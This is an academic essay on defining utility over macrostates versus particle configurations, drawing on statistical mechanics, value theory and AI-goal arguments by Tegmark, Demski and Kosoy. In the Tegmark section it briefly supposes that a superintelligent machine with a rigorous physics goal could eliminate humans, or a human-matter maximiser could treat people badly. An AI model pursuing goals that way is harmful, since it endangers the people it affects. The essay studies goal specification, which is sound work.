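# Defining utility over coarse-grained macrostates instead of microphysical states

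## Background: microstates, macrostates and utility functions

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with larger numbers for better outcomes. Philosophers and economists use these functions to work out what a person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. The outcomes are usually everyday ones, like getting wet or winning a bet. Physics describes the same outcomes in far more detail, down to the position of each particle, and "getting wet" covers an enormous number of these detailed possibilities. One can therefore ask at which level of description to assign the numbers. Most of the vocabulary for making this question precise comes from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how bulk matter behaves from the motion of its particles.

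### A gas and its descriptions

A microstate of a gas in a closed container is a complete specification of the gas at the finest level under consideration. In classical physics, it consists of the position and momentum of every molecule. Position and momentum take three numbers each, so the microstate of a gas with n molecules consists of 6n numbers. Let x be one microstate and X the set of all of them. Experimenters measure volume, pressure and temperature, never x itself, and vast numbers of microstates agree on all three. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) notes that swapping the positions and momenta of two molecules changes the microstate but not the large-scale condition of the gas.

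A macrostate is the set of all microstates that share a higher-level description, such as all those with a given volume, pressure and temperature. Every microstate fits exactly one such description, so the macrostates don't overlap and together cover X. Mathematicians call such a division a partition and its pieces cells. Coarse-graining is the map π that sends each microstate to its cell; the word can also mean choosing that map. Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, distinguishes the description from the set of microstates that fit it. But a gas satisfies the description exactly when its microstate is in the set, so "macrostate" can usually refer to either.

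Macrostates differ greatly in size, and entropy measures their size. Boltzmann's standard formula is S = k log W, where W is the number of microstates in the macrostate and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Positions and momenta vary continuously, so for a classical gas W is a volume in X rather than a count. Planck's constant, which comes from quantum physics, supplies the unit for that volume (Baez 2024, *What is Entropy?*).

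Baez also works this out for ordinary hydrogen. At standard temperature and pressure, its entropy is 130.68 joules per kelvin per mole, or about 23 bits per molecule. Specifying the microstate would therefore take the answers to about 23 yes-or-no questions for every molecule, and a mole contains 6 × 10²³ molecules. This means the macrostate "a mole of hydrogen at standard temperature and pressure" covers roughly 2 to the power 1.4 × 10²⁵ microstates.

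We can classify a gas by its pressure and temperature only in equilibrium, when nothing visible is changing, because thermodynamics doesn't define those quantities otherwise. If a gas fills the left half of a container and someone removes the dividing wall, the gas rushes into the right half and for a while has no single pressure by which to classify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers on the subject pay little attention to what exactly their macrostates are. One proposed fix is to define macrostates using quantities that vary from place to place inside the gas.

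### A box with four particles

The definitions are easier to check in a much smaller system of four particles, numbered 1 to 4, each in either the left or the right half of a box. A microstate specifies only which half each particle is in, so it can be written as a string of four letters. For example, LRRR means that particle 1 is on the left and the other three are on the right. There are 2⁴ = 16 microstates. The textbook publisher OpenStax introduces entropy with the same system, grouping the microstates by how many particles each half holds. This grouping, called the count partition here, has five cells.

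| Particles on the left | Microstates | Size of cell | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | RRRR | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | LRRR, RLRR, RRLR, RRRL | 4 | 1.39k |
| 2 | LLRR, LRLR, LRRL, RLLR, RLRL, RRLL | 6 | 1.79k |
| 3 | LLLR, LLRL, LRLL, RLLL | 4 | 1.39k |
| 4 | LLLL | 1 | 0 |

If all 16 microstates are equally likely, the chance of an even split is 6 in 16, while the chance that all four particles are in the same half is only 2 in 16. N particles have 2ᴺ microstates, and the share that are lopsided shrinks toward zero as N grows. This is part of the usual explanation for why a gas spreads out to fill its container and nobody sees it gather again in one half. Boltzmann did the same kind of counting on a larger scale. He divided the possible positions and momenta of a single particle into cells and counted how many particles fell in each, ignoring which particle was which.

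There are other ways to partition the same 16 microstates. The particle-1 partition groups them by whether particle 1 is on the left or the right, which gives two cells of eight. The parity partition groups them by whether the number of particles on the left is even or odd, which also gives two cells of eight. The even cell contains the microstates with 0, 2 or 4 particles on the left (1 + 6 + 1), and the odd cell contains those with 1 or 3 (4 + 4).

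One partition refines another if every cell of the first lies inside a single cell of the second. The count partition refines the parity partition, since anyone who knows that three particles are on the left also knows that the number is odd. A partition's grain is how finely it divides the microstates, so the count partition has a finer grain than the parity partition.

However, neither the count partition nor the particle-1 partition refines the other, even though the first has five cells and the second has two. LRRR and RLRR share a cell of the count partition, since each has one particle on the left, but particle 1 is on different sides. LRRR and LLLL both have particle 1 on the left but have different counts. The parity and particle-1 partitions are also incomparable. LRRR and RLRR are both odd but have particle 1 on different sides, and LRRR and LLRR both have particle 1 on the left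 but differ in parity.

The common refinement of two incomparable partitions keeps every distinction made by either. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, defines it as the partition whose cells are the non-empty overlaps between the cells of the originals. For the count and particle-1 partitions, this gives eight cells, four of size 1 and four of size 3. Partitions range from the finest, which discards nothing because each of the 16 microstates has its own cell, to the coarsest, which loses every distinction by putting them all in one cell. The 16 microstates have 10,480,142,147 partitions in total, and most correspond to nothing anyone would want to know about the box. As Palessandro points out, a mathematically possible partition need not be physically meaningful, and different questions about a system can call for different partitions.

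Real gases have the same structure on a larger scale. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore describe a hierarchy of macrostates. The top level uses bulk quantities for the whole gas, the next uses densities that vary from place to place, and the third uses the number of molecules in each small region of position and momentum. Many macrostates at a lower level correspond to one at a higher level. Measuring different quantities can also give the same partition. For an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, measuring pressure and volume sorts the microstates exactly as measuring temperature and entropy does. Physicists and philosophers still argue about what makes one partition better than another, and about whether macrostates are properties of the gas or depend on the people observing it.

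### Utility and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains utility with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella the walker ends up dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it does not (utility 10). The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

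EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the person does A. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The theory's basic rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so the walker should take the umbrella.

The best choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order, because the gaps determine which risks are worth taking. Suppose the utilities are 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The outcomes rank as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is better. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change how the choices rank.

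Most decision theorists now take utility numbers to measure a person's preferences, which need not be selfish. The philosopher John Broome takes them to measure which outcomes are objectively better. The formula is the same on either reading, so it can apply to ethics as well as to individual choice.

"Wet" in this example covers countless microstates, with the water in different places and the walker's molecules in different arrangements, and all of them get the number 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly treats each outcome as a set of possibilities, and the outcomes together as a partition of everything that could happen. Whoever writes down an ordinary decision problem therefore chooses a very coarse partition, usually without comment.

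### Supervenience

Philosophers call the dependence of higher-level facts on lower-level ones "supervenience". A set of properties A supervenes on a set of properties B if no two things can differ in their A-properties without differing in their B-properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, so that arrangement supervenes on the canvas's microphysical properties. The forgery matches the original in every particle but has a different history, so being a genuine El Greco does not supervene on those properties. For facts like this, philosophers often compare whole worlds instead of single objects.

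In statistical mechanics, macrostates supervene on microstates, so the pressure of a gas cannot change unless the position or momentum of at least one molecule changes. This holds only for properties that the microstate contains enough information to determine. Frigg notes that the colour and smell of a gas do not supervene on its mechanical configuration, and so fall outside the theory.

Many philosophers think that value supervenes as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible that a second act could match this one in the sum, the method, the customers' trust, the consequences and every other such respect, and yet be right. The entry also shows how hard it is to specify the facts on which ethical facts supervene. "Natural" facts are the usual candidate, though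 philosophers disagree about what counts as natural. Supervenience is transitive, so anyone who thinks that value supervenes on the natural facts of a world, and that those supervene on its microphysical facts, must accept that two worlds with the same microstate have the same value.

This conclusion rules out giving two different values to one microstate, but it leaves open whether two different microstates can have the same value. Someone who accepts it could give every microstate its own number, or give a single number to all the microstates in which ten people are alive and well. Supervenience also doesn't explain why the underlying facts fix the value. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who found supervenience "usually quite uninteresting by itself" and thought the interesting part was why it holds.

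In the four-particle box, someone who earns a pound for each particle on the left, and cares about nothing else, can assign utilities to the five cells of the count partition. Someone betting on the position of particle 1 can use the particle-1 partition, and someone betting that the number on the left will be even can use the parity partition. Only a person who cared about the exact arrangement would need all 16 microstates. In each case the terms of the bet determine what to assign utilities to, but a whole world with people in it comes with no such terms. Someone evaluating a world must therefore decide whether to assign utilities to its microstates or its macrostates and, if to macrostates, which partition to use.

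## What it means to assign value to macrostates

The proposal has two ingredients. One is a partition of X, with its coarse-graining map π. The other is a macro-utility, a function V that gives each cell a number. Together they also give every microstate a number, since one can find the cell that x belongs to and read off its value:

U(x) = V(π(x))

This U is the induced micro-utility. In the four-particle box example, someone who earns a pound for each particle on the left assigns the five cells of the count partition V-values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. LRRR, RLRR, RRLR and RRRL each have one particle on the left, so U is 1 for all four.

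V and U also produce the same expected utilities. The probability of a macrostate m is the total probability of its microstates, which all have the value V(m), so

Σ P(x) × U(x) = Σ P(m) × V(m)

where the first sum runs over microstates and the second over macrostates. If all 16 microstates are equally likely, the second sum is (1×0 + 4×1 + 6×2 + 4×3 + 1×4)/16 = 2, and going through the 16 strings one by one also gives £2. Someone who decides with V will therefore make the same choices as someone who decides with U.

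Supervenience doesn't decide the issue either, because U depends only on x and so satisfies it automatically. Someone who defines utility over macrostates can agree that the state of the particles determines how good the world is.

### Three readings of the proposal

Since V and U always give the same numbers, the claim that "utility belongs to macrostates" must mean something more specific, and it could mean at least three things.

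The weakest claim is that microstates in the same cell are equally good. A utility function U on the box can take up to 16 different values, but at most five if it must be constant on each cell of the count partition. A bet on particle 1 being on the left violates this restriction, because LRRR wins and RLRR, in the same cell, loses. The philosopher David Wallace uses the equality claim in his axiom that rational agents are indifferent between the microstates of a macrostate. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Mandolesi, 2017) examines this axiom.

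A stronger reading, the explanation claim, is that the macrostate explains the microstate's value. For example, a certain arrangement of particles is good because ten people are alive and well in it. The formula U(x) = V(π(x)) can't express this, because an equation doesn't show which side explains the other. Someone could value each arrangement directly, find that arrangements in the same macrostate have equal value, and define V from those values. That person would accept the equality claim but reject the explanation claim. The explanation claim does imply the equality claim, because if the macrostate alone explains how good a microstate is, microstates that share a macrostate must have the same value.

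The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) distinguishes what a value depends on from where it comes from. A pleasant experience's value depends on the fact that it is pleasant, but doesn't derive from some other good thing. Similarly, microphysical facts could determine how good a world is without being what is good about it. The explanation claim also has consequences beyond the microstates in X. If physicists discovered a level of detail below the present one, V would still apply to ten people who are alive and well, while anyone who valued arrangements directly would have to assign values again to the more detailed arrangements.

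The most radical reading is a non-existence claim, that there is no utility over microstates. This is false as a claim about functions, because the formula defines one, so it has to be a claim about what the function measures. A function can assign to every telephone number the height of its owner, but the height describes the owner, not the number. If utilities measure preferences, one might argue that nobody has preferences between arrangements of 10²⁵ molecules that they could never tell apart or even describe. U would then be derived from V without measuring any preferences between microstates. The non-existence claim conflicts with both other readings, which assume that microstates have values. Anyone who makes it must also explain what the value of a macrostate consists in, if not the values of its microstates. One explanation treats values as averages over the ways a description could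 be true, which requires no lowest level.

### Why the partition has to come first

So far the proposal excludes nothing, because every micro-utility is also a macro-utility on some partition. For any micro-utility U, we can partition the microstates by putting two in the same cell exactly when U gives them the same number. If V gives each cell the number its members share, then V(π(x)) = U(x) for every microstate x, where π(x) is the cell containing x.

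Suppose someone assigns 1 to LRRL and RRLR and 0 to the other 14 microstates. The two favoured strings differ in how many particles are on the left, in whether that number is even, and in where particle 1 is. This assignment is a macro-utility on a partition with only two cells, fewer than the count partition has, even though it looks as microscopic as a preference could be. A person who gives all 16 microstates different numbers has a macro-utility on the finest partition.

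If the partition is given in advance, however, a macro-utility V on it can induce U exactly when the partition refines U's classes of equal value. If V induces U, the members of each cell share a value, so the cell lies inside one class. Conversely, if every cell lies inside one class, V can give each cell the value its members share. A bet that the number on the left will be even passes this test for the count partition, with V equal to 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1 for counts of 0 through 4, but the bet on particle 1 fails it.

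The proposal therefore has content only if something other than V fixes the partition. If utility belongs to macrostates that record only how many people are alive and well, it can't also depend on where the dust lies on the Moon, but saying that utility belongs to some macrostates or other rules out no preferences at all. The partition might be based on physics, the limits of perception, or ethics. An ethical theory of which things are good for their own sake identifies some of the differences that matter without settling how much they matter. Such a theory isn't fully independent of V, since a list of good things is already a partial account of value.

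### Which things have final value

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses the term "intrinsic value", introduces it by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need may be good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs may be good because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that the thing is simply good.

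Philosophers disagree about where the chain stops. Hedonists stop at pleasant experiences. G. E. Moore found this absurd, because it implies that a world with nothing but pleasure is better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty. William Frankena's list of goods includes life, health, knowledge and friendship, but also peace and a just distribution of goods and evils. The last two are hard to locate in any single person, so societies or institutions may have final value too.

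Each view of what matters sets a minimum level of detail for the partition. If only experiences matter, two microstates that contain the same experiences can share a cell, no matter how much their governments differ. If knowledge matters as well, the partition has to separate microstates in which a person knows the truth from those in which an elaborate deception gives that person the same experiences. If institutions matter in themselves, it has to separate microstates with different institutions even when their inhabitants fare equally well.

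Philosophers also disagree about what kind of entity can be good. A macrostate is a set, which is an abstract object. Miles Tucker argues that only concrete things such as lives can have final value, and that abstract objects can model good things without being good themselves. Roderick Chisholm, by contrast, assigned value to states of affairs, including ones that never come about, which makes it easy to compare two possible outcomes when at most one will be real. Defining a macro-utility doesn't require settling this dispute, because V(m) can stand for how good things would be if m came about, regardless of what kind of entity would have that value.

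### Organic unities

V gives one number to a whole world. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that one can't assume the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called this the principle of organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object nobody is aware of has little or no value, and that the same is often true of mere consciousness, but that consciousness of a beautiful object has great value. If he is right, adding up the values of the good and bad things in a world may not give the value of that world.

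Moore held that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it, and that the extra value that comes from combining parts belongs only to the whole. Inferring that the parts share in this extra value would be like inferring that each of two stones is two because together they are two.

Suppose someone earns £1 for each particle on the left side of the four-particle box. Moving particle 1 from right to left always adds £1, so the value of an arrangement is a sum of fixed contributions from the particles. If a bet instead pays £1 when the number of particles on the left is even, particle 1 has no fixed contribution. Moving it to the left loses the pound when RRRR becomes LRRR, but wins it when RLRR becomes LLRR. Both utilities depend only on the number of particles on the left, so both are macro-utilities on the count partition. A utility over macrostates can therefore be a sum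 of the values of the parts, but it doesn't have to be.

*Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) collects several ethical examples. Many people think a life that steadily improves is better than one that steadily worsens, even if the good and bad days add up to the same total. Malicious pleasure is a harder case. Pleasure is good and suffering is bad, so if values simply add up, then once someone is suffering, things get better if somebody else enjoys the sight.

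Defenders of addition have replies. Fred Feldman suggests that people prefer lives with improvement and variety because these have good effects. Kant held that happiness is good only when a person with a good will has it. On that view, the malicious pleasure adds nothing. Michael Zimmerman replies that "someone is pleased" lacks enough detail to have any value. Only being pleased at some particular thing is good or bad, so malicious pleasure is a single bad item with no valuable parts to add. In the terms used here, his objection is that the description is too coarse. It groups together cases that differ in value, so no single number fits them all.

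### Counting each good once

Anyone who adds up the values of a whole's parts has to decide which parts to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this can go wrong. If a whole consists of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, its value should be 60. But the pairs of goods are also parts of the whole, worth 30, 40 and 50, and including them brings the total to 180.

*Towards an Account of Basic Final Value* (Perrine, 2023) describes a subtler version of this error. George sits down after a hard day and enjoys a beer. He has some pleasure, he has some pleasure in his beer, and he has a great deal of pleasure in his beer. These are three different states of affairs, and each seems good, but there is only one pleasure. The error comes from counting the same event at three levels of detail.

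The usual solution is to separate basic from non-basic final value. A state has basic final value if it is good regardless of its connections to other good things, and non-basic final value if it is good only because of such connections. To evaluate a world, one adds only the basic values. Gilbert Harman pointed out the need for a notion of basic value in 1967, but he gave no precise account of it and saw no way to show that all other values can be derived by summing basic values.

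Feldman later proposed that a basic state attributes one core valuable property to something, such as a certain amount of pleasure to a person at a particular time. On his view, each basic state has a definite value that no larger whole can cancel, and the value of a world is the sum of the values of its basic states. Zimmerman instead proposed that a state is basic if it has value and none of its proper parts does.

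Perrine argues that neither proposal works as it stands. Feldman requires a basic state to contain only essential information but doesn't say what it must be essential for, so one could count both George's great pleasure and the vaguer fact that George had some pleasure. The objection to Zimmerman uses the example of Tully, who acts kindly from a stable character trait and with just the right amount of benevolence. Suppose the fact that he does so has basic value. The less specific fact that Tully acted kindly with some amount of benevolence is presumably good too, and it is part of the more specific fact, so the specific fact has a valuable part and fails Zimmerman's test. If the argument holds in general, no state passes, and there are no basic values to add up. Zimmerman could reply that the vaguer fact has no value, as he says of bare pleasure, but that is harder to believe of kindness.

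Even with a correct list of basic goods, we would still have to decide whether to add up their values. *Rossian Totalism About Intrinsic Value* (Oliveira, 2016) compares a world of 10 million people, whose lives are worth 100 each, with a world of 300 million people, whose lives are barely worth living at 5 each. The totals are 1 billion and 1.5 billion, so Feldman's rule favours the second world. Oliveira finds this unacceptable and concludes that whole worlds are organic unities, in which basic goods only sometimes contribute their value.

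Macrostates raise a further difficulty because each is a disjunction of microstates, meaning that the world is in this one, or that one, or another. Suppose that John's pleasure is worth 10 and Jane's displeasure is worth −20. The state in which both occur is plausibly worth −10, but there is no obvious way to calculate a value for "John is pleased or Jane is displeased". Zimmerman holds that disjunctive states have no final value at all, which would apply to macrostates as well. The equality claim removes this difficulty, because if all the microstates in a cell are equally good, the cell can take the value they share.

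### A flourishing town

Imagine a town of 1,000 citizens, each with a good life worth 10. Since they are all doing well, one might also say that the town is flourishing and give that a value of 10,000, the sum of the values of their lives. Its ten neighbourhoods are flourishing too, each with a value of 1,000. Now compare the town with 1,500 people who live equally good lives on scattered farms and belong to no community.

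| Items counted | Town | Farms |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Citizens and town | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Citizens, neighbourhoods and town | 30,000 | 15,000 |

Counting both the citizens and the town reverses the ranking, even though "the town is flourishing" only summarises how its citizens are doing. If everybody lived in exactly one town, this mistake would double every total without changing the ranking. The ranking changes here because some people belong to more levels of organisation than others. A similar problem arises if minds can overlap.

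The town might also have value of its own. If its self-government and traditions are worth 2,000 beyond what they do for the citizens, the total is 12,000, with no double counting. We can test whether someone believes in this extra value by asking whether the world would be worse without the town's institutions if every citizen's life stayed the same. Only someone who says yes needs a partition fine enough to put the two worlds in different cells.

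This test takes some care because the town may be part of what makes the citizens' lives good. In *What Is Group Well-Being?*, Wiland (2022) uses the term "top-down dependence" for cases where a person is better off simply because a group they belong to is thriving. If belonging to a thriving town accounts for one of the ten units in each citizen's life, the first total of 10,000 already includes 1,000 units of the town's flourishing. Adding those units again for the town would repeat the original mistake.

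### Whether institutions matter only through persons

Most philosophers of well-being think that institutions matter only through persons. Wiland quotes L. W. Sumner: "Collectivities have no interests to be promoted beyond those of individuals." In *Group agents and moral status*, Lovett and Riedener give the argument that only conscious beings can fare well or badly, and organisations aren't conscious.

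Lovett and Riedener accept that ordinary morality seems to point the other way. If you break a promise to a university, you seem to wrong the university, even if everyone who dealt with you has since left. An adult who grew up in an orphanage seems to owe it gratitude, even if the staff only did their jobs and none of them has a personal claim to thanks. Lovett and Riedener conclude that one can't simply replace an organisation with its members. They propose that people have an interest in taking part in successful collective action, and that respecting this interest means treating organisations as if they had claims, even though they have none.

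Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, rejects the premise about consciousness. On many theories, well-being consists in getting what one wants or in goods such as achievement. A firm can aim at profits and achieve things, so these theories imply that it can fare well or badly even if it isn't conscious. Takahashi also describes a company that raises its salaries and dividends for no good reason, which benefits the employees and shareholders but doesn't seem to benefit the company. Wiland suspects that whether a group has its own well-being depends on the kind of group. A corporation may have well-being that is independent of its members', while a crowd waiting for a shop to open probably doesn't.

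Takahashi's company example is a good reason to think that an organisation's interests can diverge from those of its members, but a weaker reason to include organisations in V. A villain's health can be good for him without it being good that he is healthy, and the same could be true of a company's profits. Takahashi leaves this open and is inclined to give groups only partial moral status. Moore's principle could also justify including a town in V, even if the town has no well-being, because people living well together could form a whole that is worth more than their lives taken one by one. The individualist can answer that living well together is already part of how well their lives go, and we can't settle this disagreement from the numbers alone.

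Even a strict individualist may need to evaluate groups in practice. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, holds that individual people are the ultimate source of value, but that it still makes sense to ask how a social group is faring. In the mid-to-late twentieth century, women in some societies changed the roles open to them at home and at work. Much of the benefit went to people who did not yet exist and whom nobody could have identified, so an evaluator who wanted to count that benefit at the time had to describe it as a change in the position of women. This evaluator uses macrostates that mention social groups but rejects the explanation claim for them, because the change is valuable on account of how individual lives go.

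## The arguments against a utility function over particle configurations

Every macro-utility induces a utility function over microstates, but particle configurations may still be the wrong place to start when working out what matters. Max Tegmark, Abram Demski and Peter de Blanc have each given an argument that supports this. All three were asking what goals artificial agents could have, but most of their premises apply to people too.

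### Tegmark's argument from physics

Most goals that people give to machines have a limited context. Winning a chess game is an example, and everyone can tell whether a machine has done it. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, considers a machine far more intelligent than people, whose goal would have to cover the whole future of life in the universe. His argument has five steps:

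1. Leaving quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time.
2. A function that measures how good arrangements are would need a value for each of more than a googolplex of them. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.)
3. The vast majority of these arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, so human experience gives no guidance about how good they are.
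4. Words like "good", "happy" and "meaningful" have their origin in human evolution, so they may have no rigorous definition.
5. Some functions of the particle arrangement do have rigorous definitions, but there is no reason to believe that maximising any of them would guarantee humanity's survival.

Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable.

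However, a goal doesn't have to describe a final arrangement. Tegmark himself doubts that physics has a well-defined end of time, and notes that an arrangement reached earlier usually wouldn't last. Assigning utility to whole histories, so that x describes everything that ever happens, avoids both problems.

The number of arrangements is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because one rule can cover any number of cases. "One pound for each particle on the left" gives a value to all 16 microstates of the four-particle box, and it also works for 10²⁵ particles. A coarse partition could put every lifeless arrangement in a single cell. Someone would still have to decide the cell's value and whether any of the strange arrangements contain something worth caring about, but they wouldn't have to make a googolplex of separate judgements.

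Tegmark lists several functions that can probably be defined rigorously, including coarse-grained entropy, the computing capacity of the universe, the amount of consciousness, and the share of matter in the form of humans or E. coli. He finds entropy an unattractive goal because maximising it leads to a uniform universe in which nothing changes. More consciousness isn't always better either, since 10 billion people in unbearable suffering seem worse than 9 billion happy ones.

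These examples make it doubtful that only physics can supply a definable goal. Coarse-grained entropy depends on a partition as well as on the particles. LLLL has an entropy of 0 on the count partition, where it has a cell to itself, but k log 8, or about 2.08k, on the particle-1 partition, where it shares a cell with seven other microstates. Defining the share of matter in human form requires a rule for telling which collections of particles are humans. Anyone with such a rule could also define the number of living humans, which is the kind of macrostate the proposal needs.

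Calling a goal "definable" could mean that some function maps particle arrangements to the right values, or that somebody is able to write that function down. If happiness depends only on microphysical facts (supervenience), such a function exists for happiness, as it does for entropy. Nobody has written one down for "happy" or for "human", although "human" may be easier. Tegmark's argument is therefore a good account of how little anyone can currently write down, but it doesn't establish that desirable goals have no definition.

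Tegmark's doubt about maximising consciousness amounts to an objection that the goal is too coarse, because it puts suffering and happiness in the same cell. A finer partition would separate them. He also argues that humans aren't the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligent machine with a rigorous goal could achieve more by eliminating them. This is a serious reason not to maximise entropy or computing capacity, but it is a weaker objection to goals that mention people. For example, a machine that maximised the share of matter in human form would have no reason to eliminate humans, though it might treat them badly.

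### Reductive utility and the button

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) describes a view he calls "reductive utility", which has three tenets. The first is that the possible worlds an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe. The second is that a utility function from these worlds to real numbers represents the agent's preferences. The third is that this function is computable, so a program could approximate the utility of any world to any desired accuracy. Demski hadn't seen anyone defend this view in writing but expected that many people assumed much of it.

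If a world is described only by facts about quarks, the description does not explicitly include beauty or consciousness. The utility function of someone who cares about both must therefore contain a method for detecting each from quark positions. This is a strange account of human preferences, because people value beauty without having any idea how to recognise it in a list of quark positions.

Demski's objection to computability is more technical. Let a world be an infinite string of 0s and 1s, where each digit records whether some basic physical statement is true. A program computes the utility function U if, given a world and a margin of error ε, it prints a number within ε of that world's utility and then stops. Before stopping, it reads only finitely many digits. If a second world has the same digits in those places, the program prints the same number for it, so the two utilities differ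 by at most 2ε. Every computable utility function is therefore continuous, meaning that digits far enough along the string make almost no difference to the utility.

Some simple preferences break this rule. In Demski's example, an agent gets 10 if it pushes a button on any day and −10 if it never does. The string 000100... represents a world in which the agent pushes the button on day 4. Suppose a program could compute this utility to within 1. Given the string of all zeros, it would have to print a number between −11 and −9 after reading, say, the first 500 digits. Given a string with 500 zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and print the same number, but the utility of that world is 10. So no such program exists. A defender of reductive utility may be glad to exclude this preference, since it leads to paradoxes about procrastination. Anyone who finds the preference reasonable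 has to give up at least one of the tenets.

The button doesn't favour macrostates over microstates, though, because the difficulty comes from infinite futures, however fine or coarse the states are. The agent's preference is already a macro-utility on a partition with only two cells, "pushed at some time" and "never pushed". V is trivial to compute, since its only values are 10 and −10, but no program can compute the coarse-graining map π. Demski objects to making the two cells the only possible worlds, because an agent observes individual days and two worlds are too few to represent what it sees. When the number of microstates is finite, even the most detailed utility function is computable, because a program can contain a table of all its values.

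Demski later acknowledged that he had combined several separate points into a "false dichotomy". His own alternative assigns utilities directly to propositions, so an agent needs only a probability that it will ever push the button. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a review of the post that this probability may be uncomputable too. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent pushes the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. The probability of any particular pattern of pushes over the first hundred days is easy to compute. But the probability that the agent ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops, a number called Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute.

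Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs discontinuous preferences, which can leave an agent without a best plan. For example, if pushing the button on day n were worth 10 − 1/n, the agent would always do better by waiting one more day, but never pushing it would be the worst outcome.

### A macroscopic utility function

Kosoy agrees with Demski that utility needn't be about quarks, but sees no reason to give up utility functions. In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and states in a theory. Kosoy proposes defining the utility function over whichever ontology the agent's values are about. The agent then learns how this macroscopic world behaves, using a model that may involve atoms or quantum fields. For example, someone who cares about people has a model of what a person is, with many adjustable details, and anything that fits the model counts as a person. Physics helps to predict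 what will happen to these people, but the utility function isn't defined in terms of physics.

Demski doubted that human values stay within one ontology. A person can see the same situation both as an economist would and as a hippie would, and reconciling the two views takes philosophical work that may never be finished. Kosoy answered that human preferences may be only partly coherent and may change over time, so a formal theory of rational agents doesn't have to reconcile them. She also claimed only that a model of persons exists, not that anybody could write it out.

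This proposal defines utility over macrostates and leaves the agent to discover the coarse-graining map later. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) argues that one can't simply add such a map to a physical theory. The argument concerns an agent that prefers simple hypotheses. Once a hypothesis includes a complicated map for finding paperclips among the particles, adding a law such as "if all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles" makes it only slightly more complex. (The fine-structure constant sets the strength of electromagnetism.) A physicist would dismiss this law because paperclips play no special part in physics, but the agent would take it seriously because its hypothesis already contains the description of a paperclip.

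Kosoy and Appel avoid the map by assigning value to computations. Their agent has beliefs about the physical universe, the outputs of programs, and how the two are connected. It represents these beliefs as a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by its worst expected result over the set. A mathematical procedure called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. A calculator working out 7 × 9 meets this condition because its display would change if the answer were different. The utility function depends only on which programs are running and what they output.

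Two physical states that run the same programs with the same outputs therefore have the same value, whatever they are made of. This is roughly a macro-utility whose cells are defined by computations, and a new theory of particles can't make it meaningless. But the agent must treat a simulation of a thing as equal to the thing itself. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy accepted the odd consequence that the agent couldn't distinguish a quantum universe that simulates a classical one from a classical universe that simulates a quantum one.

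Someone also has to choose the computations. To give an agent the goal of making diamonds, one must specify a simulated physics in which "diamond" is defined, either by its large-scale properties or by its molecular structure. Kosoy and Appel point out that these definitions might agree in our universe and disagree in others, and they think there is no single right choice.

The original theory had a more serious restriction, the monotonicity principle, which implies that an agent can never be worse off because more programs are running. A finer description of the universe might always reveal programs that a coarser one missed, so the agent can never be certain that a given program isn't running. If it disliked a program, the worst case would always be that the program was running, whatever the agent did, so the dislike couldn't affect its choices. A selfish agent of this kind must treat its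 own death as the worst possible outcome, and an unselfish one can't consider a world of misery worse than the destruction of everything that matters. Most people can imagine worlds that would be worse than nothing. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

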